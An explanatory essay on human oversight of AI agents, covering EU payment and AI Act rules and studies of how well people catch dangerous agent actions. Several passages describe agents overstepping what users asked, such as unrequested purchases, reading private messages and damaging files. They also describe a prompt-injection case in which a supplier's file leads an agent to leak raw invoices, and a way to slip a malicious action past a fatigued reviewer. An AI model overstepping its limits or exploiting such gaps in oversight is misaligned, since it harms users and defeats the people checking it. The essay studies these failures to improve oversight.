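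An intent mandate also does not obviously satisfy strong customer authentication, because it sets a price cap rather than an exact amount and allows any shop rather than naming a payee. The amount is easier to deal with, since the existing standards already let a customer approve a maximum that a hotel blocks on her card before anyone knows the final bill. There is no similar way to leave the payee open. She could name ten acceptable shops, but the agent would then miss an eleventh that might be cheaper or might be fraudulent.

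The EU is replacing its payment rules but seems likely to keep tying authentication to a specific amount and payee. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new Payment Services Regulation kept this requirement, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the regulation in November 2025.

Britain inherited the requirement from the EU and is moving further away from it. In March 2026 the FCA promised to consider whether agents' payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). The government has since confirmed that it will remove strong customer authentication from legislation and leave the matter to the FCA, according to A&O Shearman. The government is also consulting on who should bear the loss when an agent makes a payment the customer did not authorise. Its definition of agentic payments, quoted by Freshfields, covers agents that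 "approve" payments as well as initiate them.

The British Treasury still wants legal rules that "unambiguously assign accountability when autonomous agents transact", Pinsent Masons reports. According to PwC's summary, the Mills Review recommends frameworks for agents that cover consent mandates, identity, control and liability. If Britain adopts such rules, a customer could remain answerable for the limits she signed without approving each purchase, much as a trading firm is answerable for its own limits.

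That would also provide one of the comparisons the claim has lacked. The same shopping agents would probably operate in London and Paris under different rules on consent. If they asked customers for consent less often in London, the law would be the most likely reason, and the banks' fraud and refund figures could show whether customers lost more money in London or Paris.

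## The EU AI Act and data protection law: oversight built into the product

European payment law makes a customer approve a particular payment. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works more like the EU's laws on lifts and toys, which set requirements a manufacturer has to meet before selling the product. One of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems is human oversight. It divides the work of oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a software company sells a refund agent to a retailer, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

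### Which agents the rules cover

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and credit scoring. Refunds are not on the list, so most of the Act's oversight rules do not apply to an agent sold only for refunds.

But many companies sell agents as general assistants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed. A vendor who advertises one agent for refunds, recruitment and credit checks would therefore have to meet the oversight rules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission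 may still change them.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the same draft, because it doesn't change what the system is for. As a partial exception, a provider can decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks grades that a teacher has already given and will not change them without proper human review. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) objects that the teacher may defer to the software anyway, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment beforehand. A provider could therefore use a nominal reviewer to avoid the oversight rules.

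### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act's oversight rules, in *Article 14* (European Commission), require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards, such as accuracy and cybersecurity requirements. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, such as an alarm, or specify them for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person review large refunds.

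The provider must also enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The words "safe state" matter for agents. If a manager stops a refund agent after it pays the customer but before it cancels the replacement order, the customer gets both the money and the goods.

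Nothing on this list requires the overseer to approve each action. Someone on the loop who gets alerts and can stop the agent could be enough, if she can do the job properly. Article 14 also doesn't require a record of who made a given decision, so for most systems it doesn't demand attributable human control.

### Two people for each match

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12, on record-keeping, requires the system's logs to include their identities. This requirement for approval by identified people is the closest the Act comes to the kind of rule the claim depends on.

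Requiring two people to approve a match is also a reasonable safety measure, provided that they work independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that each reviewer wrongly accepts 30 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, nine false matches get past both of them, but all 30 do if the second reviewer copies the first. Requiring two approvals also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct matches, independent review rejects 19 percent of them.

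A draft technical standard on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), seems to recognise the problem, with sections on keeping reviewers independent and on blocking identifications that nobody has reviewed. But if lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

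### Logs and the deployer's duties

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs after it goes on sale. For most systems, the article does not require the logs to name whoever approved an output, though a vendor may have good reasons to log a manager's clicks. The draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows the same pattern, and its only section on recording reviewers is about biometric systems.

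Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and to give them the support they need. VDE, a German engineering association, also lists duties to follow the provider's instructions, use suitable input data and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

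If these rules applied to the retailer, it would have to name someone to oversee the agent, and not just anyone would qualify. A new employee who isn't allowed to reject a refund lacks authority, and a manager with 300 requests and no access to the order history arguably lacks support. At least on paper, Article 26 therefore requires the named person to be able to do the job.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

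Laux and Ruschemeier believe the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they distrust a program that is more accurate than a human.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two. Psychologists have linked automation bias to screen design, tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for the outcome. Apart from the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, most of these are up to the deployer, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. A vendor can warn the retailer's manager about it, but can't stop the retailer from giving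 her 300 refunds a day to review. They argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers would share the duty. This is plausible, but no court has yet had to decide it.

Awareness is also a weak remedy. A tired manager may know that she tends to trust the agent too much and still do so. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of giving notice, like a warning label. They also describe a less obvious risk, that a provider wanting to look careful could have the system express doubt about its outputs, which might lead overseers to reject too many of them. That would harm the deployer and the people affected, in this case honest customers who don't get their money back.

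Enforcement is harder still, because a regulator would have to show that a provider had failed to make someone aware of something, and awareness is a state of mind. One bad approval proves little, since a careful person can make the same mistake. Psychologists usually detect automation bias in experiments with many decisions, but rerunning a company's whole oversight process for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions.

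Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. In one example, software selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men for job interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80 percent. But selecting one more woman would close the gap, and European discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the software too much or judged the case sensibly.

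This problem is less serious for refunds, because the retailer can usually check afterwards whether the order existed and whether the parcel came back. The retailer could also add fake refund requests that should be refused to the manager's queue and count how many she approved. Such tests are also possible in fields where the right decision is less clear, and the EU's Joint Research Centre has run an experiment on human oversight of hiring and lending decisions.

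### The delay and the missing standards

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

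In the preamble to that law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), lawmakers partly blame the late arrival of technical standards. They also weakened a separate duty that applies to all AI systems, including a refund agent. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

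The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal. Whoever writes the oversight standard will therefore largely decide what "effective" means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines. By then they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

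The oversight standard is still a draft, and public comments closed on October 7. It sets out three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously. Judging by their names, none of these is approval before every action. The draft also has sections on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, and on testing for automation bias. The final text will address much of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism if it requires tests with real overseers, but very little of it if a written explanation of how the provider considered the problem is enough.

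The standards bodies have adopted a faster procedure for AI standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members support a draft at the comment stage, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version, so critics of the current draft may have to wait for changes. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry may capture the drafting of standards. On November 27, the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

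The Commission has promised guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, but they do not appear to be out yet. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own guide to human oversight.

Because of the delay, there are no fines, audits or court decisions under Article 14 to show how regulators will apply it. There is also no good evidence yet on whether it changes what companies build. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date may remain exempt for longer, since the rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly. A vendor might hesitate to redesign an old agent's poor approval screen if doing so could bring the agent under the Act.

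### What "effective" would mean for the refund agent

If the vendor has advertised its refund agent so broadly that the agent counts as high-risk, what the vendor must build depends on how one reads Article 14.

On one reading, Article 14 forbids rubber-stamping, because a person who approves everything unread isn't overseeing effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier lean this way, arguing that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody asks whether the measures worked. The article's stated aim of reducing risk also supports this reading.

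On the other reading, companies can comply with the article through whatever measures are easiest to document. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has been trained, whether she has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick all of these without watching her work. The article's wording partly supports this reading, since providers must build systems that people "can" oversee effectively and must "enable" them to do certain things. A vendor could argue that the system it sold could be overseen effectively, and that the retailer failed to do so.

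The two readings would lead to quite different products:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Easiest thing to document | What might make it work for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | A certificate from an online course | Practice on past refunds that the agent got wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning on the login screen | Fake bad refunds in the queue, with her score shown to her afterwards |
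| Interpret the output | A confidence score | The order history and delivery record next to the proposed refund |
| Override it | A "reject" button | Enough time for each case, and no penalty for rejecting |
| Stop it | A stop button | An alarm when refunds rise sharply, and a way to finish or undo half-completed ones |

A vendor that wanted oversight to be effective would probably not ask the manager to approve every refund. With 300 refunds in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, but she has 32 minutes if hard limits and alerts send her only the 15 strangest. The draft standard seems to allow this, since one of its three kinds of measure is intervention after an alert. The alerts would have to flag the right 15, and someone should still check a sample of the rest.

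The vendor that wanted only good paperwork wouldn't need the approval click either. The certificate, the warning and the stop button cost less and annoy the retailer less. The vendor might add an approval log because a long list of clicks would look good to an inspector, but Article 14 doesn't require one. This is a problem for the claim's building link, because the cheapest way to satisfy the Act on paper is to skip the approval step and provide an overseer with a stop button and no particular reason to press it. Chiodo and colleagues would classify that arrangement as trivial monitoring.

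The first reading seems legally sounder. Even the narrow wording rules out some bad designs, because a screen that shows only a name and an amount doesn't enable anyone to interpret the output or detect an error. But the second reading may better predict what companies do. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. Testing real overseers takes time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to other workplaces. They suggest combining a checklist with tests, for example by requiring a test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

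### When a person takes a decision outside the rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives companies a much more direct reason to involve a person in decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused $40 refund probably doesn't meet that test, but a refused credit application does. Suppose the retailer also uses an agent to decide which customers may pay for a sofa in instalments.

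The retailer could let the agent decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. But if an employee makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. The retailer therefore has a legal reason, more direct than any in the AI Act, to show an employee the agent's recommendation and have him click "refuse", even if he never catches a mistake.

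In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The employee in the example might have the authority, but his review is not meaningful oversight if he sees only the recommendation.

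The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get a full explanation, since SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

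Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as turning on whether the final decision depended decisively on the machine, even if the person responsible had real power to decide differently. This is close to the opposite of accepting a signature regardless of what the signatory examined. On this reading, a company can comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. The retailer's employee could be well trained, know about automation bias and have a working override button, but if he almost always follows the agent, a court could treat the agent's output as the decision.

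The judgment leaves it unclear how much reliance is too much. If an agent is right about 98 out of 100 applicants, a conscientious employee will agree with it most of the time, and so will one who never reads the files. A company worried about how often its staff agree with the agent could tell them to overturn one recommendation in 20, which would make the records look better but the decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

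The retailer could instead rely on the contract exception, let the agent decide all 1,000 applications a month, and have a trained employee properly review the 30 or so that customers contest. He would have far more time for each case, and the customer could tell him things that aren't in the file. But he would see only the mistakes that people complain about. Someone who gets credit she can't afford is unlikely to appeal, so the retailer would also need hard limits on lending. Because regulators interpret the contract exception narrowly, a cautious retailer may still prefer to have him click through all 1,000.

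## How well people catch errors when they must approve actions

An employee who reviews 1,000 credit recommendations a month protects applicants only if he stops some of the bad ones. In experiments, the share of errors people caught ranged from about one in twenty, for software testers late in a session, to about three in four, for volunteers who could see what the agent had done earlier.

### One dangerous command in each session

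Anthropic published the largest of the tests with AI agents in August 2026, when it dropped permission prompts as the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where the agent asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

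The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic check, in which an AI model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
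| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the check allowed it, the two together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check would stop without a person.

The gain is so small partly because the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5 percent. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

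This calculation assumes that the person and the check can each block a command. If the check could only flag commands and a person made the final decision, people who behaved as they did in the test would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands. That would make the system far more dangerous than the check alone. This is a worst case, because people would probably look harder at a flagged command than at another routine request.

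Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue or habit, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click through quickly. Fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session.

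A more serious limitation is that the testers had no stake in the code. Someone who assumes nothing in a test environment can do real damage has little reason to read carefully, and some testers may have recognised the danger and clicked "approve" anyway. A developer working on her own company's customer database might do better, though the study can't show by how much. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. But he notes that the check still missed 11 percent, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

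### Approvals in real use

The 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code's real users doesn't measure how often they catch errors, and neither does the 93 percent rate given in an earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still approves 99.9 percent of all commands.

The 39 percent rejection rate for whole plans doesn't measure how often people catch errors either, since someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. But plans are probably easier to judge than individual commands. Users review a plan once and it describes the whole task, whereas they may be asked to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day.

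Many commands reveal almost nothing to a reviewer about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

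People who see too many prompts write rules to avoid them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so these rules don't necessarily show confidence in the agent.

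Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions, which its experiment with testers could not measure. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check.

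These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and would mislead if one mode set off more false alarms. Some of the harm under manual approval may also have come from commands that the user's own rules let through without a prompt. The comparison is therefore between the automatic check and manual approval as people actually use it, including their shortcuts.

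Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automatic check, but it concedes in the engineering post that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its evidence strongly favors the check over the typical user's clicking to approve actions, but only weakly favors it over careful review, because neither comparison measured careful review separately.

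### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests could lead them to catch fewer errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for a simple system in which an automatic guard scores each proposed action for risk. The guard lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, r, is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when she sees it. It depends on her load, the number of reviews so far:

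r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is her capacity. She is perfectly reliable until her load reaches C, then loses two percentage points with every further review, but never falls below 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives:

| Load | Calculation | Chance of stopping a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 45 | 1 − 0.02 × 20 | 60% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

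Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which counted as dangerous. When the guard sent all 125 to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only 80 (64 percent), 42 percent of the dangerous actions got through, the best result at this capacity. Sending fewer helped because the reviewer handles only the last 15 of 80 actions at her minimum reliability, compared with the last 60 of 125. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best share to send is 72 percent.

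This result depends on the guard's ability to recognise harmless actions. Even the exhausted reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five, so a guard that skipped actions at random would always let more dangerous ones through the more it skipped. Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps only if it removes harmless ones that would have pushed dangerous ones further down the queue. The order of Turan's list probably also explains some of the gap between 42 and 57 percent. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 51 percent of them would get through under full review, according to the formula.

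An attacker could exploit the same weakness by placing one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends 88 percent of the harmless actions to the reviewer, she has handled 44 of them when the malicious one arrives, and she approves it about 40 percent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 percent, she has handled 13 and is still fully alert.

Turan's paper makes clear that its fatigue curve is assumed, not measured. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers also fell, from about 17 percent to about 5 percent, but Turan's most exhausted reviewer would still catch more than Anthropic's freshest testers. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. The model is therefore a reason to expect that requiring approval of every action could lower the catch rate, but it is not a reliable basis for deciding how many requests a person can handle.

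### Reviewers who caught more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. They also let through 94.1 percent of the actions the task required, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

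Part of the remaining 40 percent reflects disagreement about what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested step that many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, participants blocked about 68 percent of the overreach. Turan found similar disagreement when three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the 125 coding actions. One considered 87 safe and another only 45.

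In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of these cases, no more than those who had reviewed all 18 actions. Turan's formula would predict no improvement, since both loads are below 25, but the groups were also too small for a modest improvement to show.

A third group set its own standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent. Yet all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so a regulator who asked overseers whether they felt in control would learn little about how many errors they caught.

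People can also miss an error because the approval request contains no evidence of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a document called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. A careful reviewer could easily approve the request, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless.

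Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and the relevant history stopped 76 percent, though they typically took 33 seconds over each decision instead of 16. They also rejected 14 percent of the legitimate requests, compared with 8 percent for the conventional prompt. Many of the misses with the conventional prompt therefore happened because it lacked the information needed to spot the problem, not because people approved requests without reading them carefully.

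| Study | Bad requests | What reviewers saw | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | A description in everyday language | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller evidence | 6 of 12 | The action, the user's instruction and the history | 76% |

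None of these reviewers had anything at risk, so the lack of a stake can't by itself explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. A more likely explanation is that bad requests were rare. Someone who has just rejected two requests will read the next one with some suspicion, but someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has no particular reason to. Yan's tasks also concerned matters that most adults understand, such as money and private messages, which may have made errors easier to spot. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes, but real approval steps usually involve rare errors and long queues, so the higher figures probably overstate how well people catch errors in practice.

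In the hypothetical refund example, a manager's approval was safer than a $500 limit only if she caught more than about 57 percent of the bad refunds. Yan's participants would barely exceed that rate, and Anthropic's testers would fall far below it. A manager who sees 300 requests a day, few of them bad, and only a name and an amount for each, is in a situation much more like the testers'.

### When the machine has already given its answer

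A person reviewing an agent's proposal usually sees the recommendation before forming her own opinion. Radiologists have studied this situation in detail because biopsies and later scans can show whether the radiologist or the machine was right.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

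*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

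A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), fills that gap by testing a real AI product. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases with AI support six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 percent without AI support and 39 percent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often when they had AI support.

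The readers did better, however, when the AI raised a false alarm. Among 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39 percent with AI support and 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy breast in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the AI's false alarms on the screen. The readers could apparently reject the AI's marks but searched less well in areas it left unmarked.

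This is mildly encouraging for approval steps, because they show the reviewer the agent's proposals and let her dispute them. It is less encouraging about omissions. If a credit agent leaves a large debt out of its summary of an applicant, the employee sees no statement about the debt to dispute.

Less experienced people may also be swayed by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63 percent. Each group made only 30 readings of each kind, but the pattern matches the one in the 2023 mammography study.

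Even at their worst, when automation bias cut their contribution by nearly half, Taib's readers found 39 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5 percent of the commands that the company's automatic check had missed. The readers were specialists with a median of 14 years' experience, and they could see the whole image as well as the AI's verdict.

Both mammography studies also contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. In Taib's test, the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases by design. In a study reported by RSNA, the American radiology society, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, by the breast radiologist Pesapane, describes another favourable result, published a week after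 Taib's, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists in finding cancer. Pesapane thinks the two July studies had different results because their readers differed. The choice of cases probably matters at least as much, because an AI that is usually right can help readers overall even if it misleads them whenever it is wrong.

### Overseeing a biased system

In hiring and lending, an overseer may fail to correct an AI even when she doesn't trust it much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the EU's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. One group chose alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender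 and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow advice from the biased system as from the fair one, although a good overseer would have discounted the biased advice. They followed neither system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

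That label fits the low rate of agreement, but the advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI they favoured men. A weak influence can produce discrimination if it pushes in the same direction in every decision, even if the overseer often disagrees with the AI. An auditor who looked only at how often people overrode the AI might have concluded that the oversight was working.

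The experiment gave the professionals little reason to correct the bias. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and most of them would have earned more by following either AI. In later interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Overseers instructed and paid to choose fairly might have acted differently.

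An American experiment found that AI suggestions had a stronger influence on people's decisions. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, four of whom had equal credentials. The participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions. Having a human make the decision did not reliably remove the machine's bias in either experiment.

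### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine such results. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

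For oversight, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one of the pooled studies, for example, the AI classified pictures of birds correctly 73 percent of the time and people 81 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 percent and people only 55 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. As with the hotel reviews, Anthropic's testers were far worse than the automatic check at spotting dangerous commands.

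The older experiments mostly used AI that predates today's models, but the same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever did better alone, by 0.35, so better AI has evidently not removed the problem. The shortfall is based on 171 comparisons from studies that also tested the AI by itself.

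These averages don't transfer directly to an approval step. In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems in the first analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so she could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A manager who can only approve or reject an agent's proposed refunds can't add a bad one. She can only make mistakes by approving bad refunds or rejecting valid ones. If the agent's refunds are mostly sound, a careless manager who rejects many of them could still do more harm than good, but one who approves everything wastes her time without changing the losses.

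She could do damage indirectly if the company relied on her and dropped another safeguard. The experiments did not test this because they held the rest of the system fixed.

The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. When people must approve actions, they instead review decisions the AI has already made. They add most when they have information the AI lacks, such as that the customer phoned yesterday to withdraw the claim.

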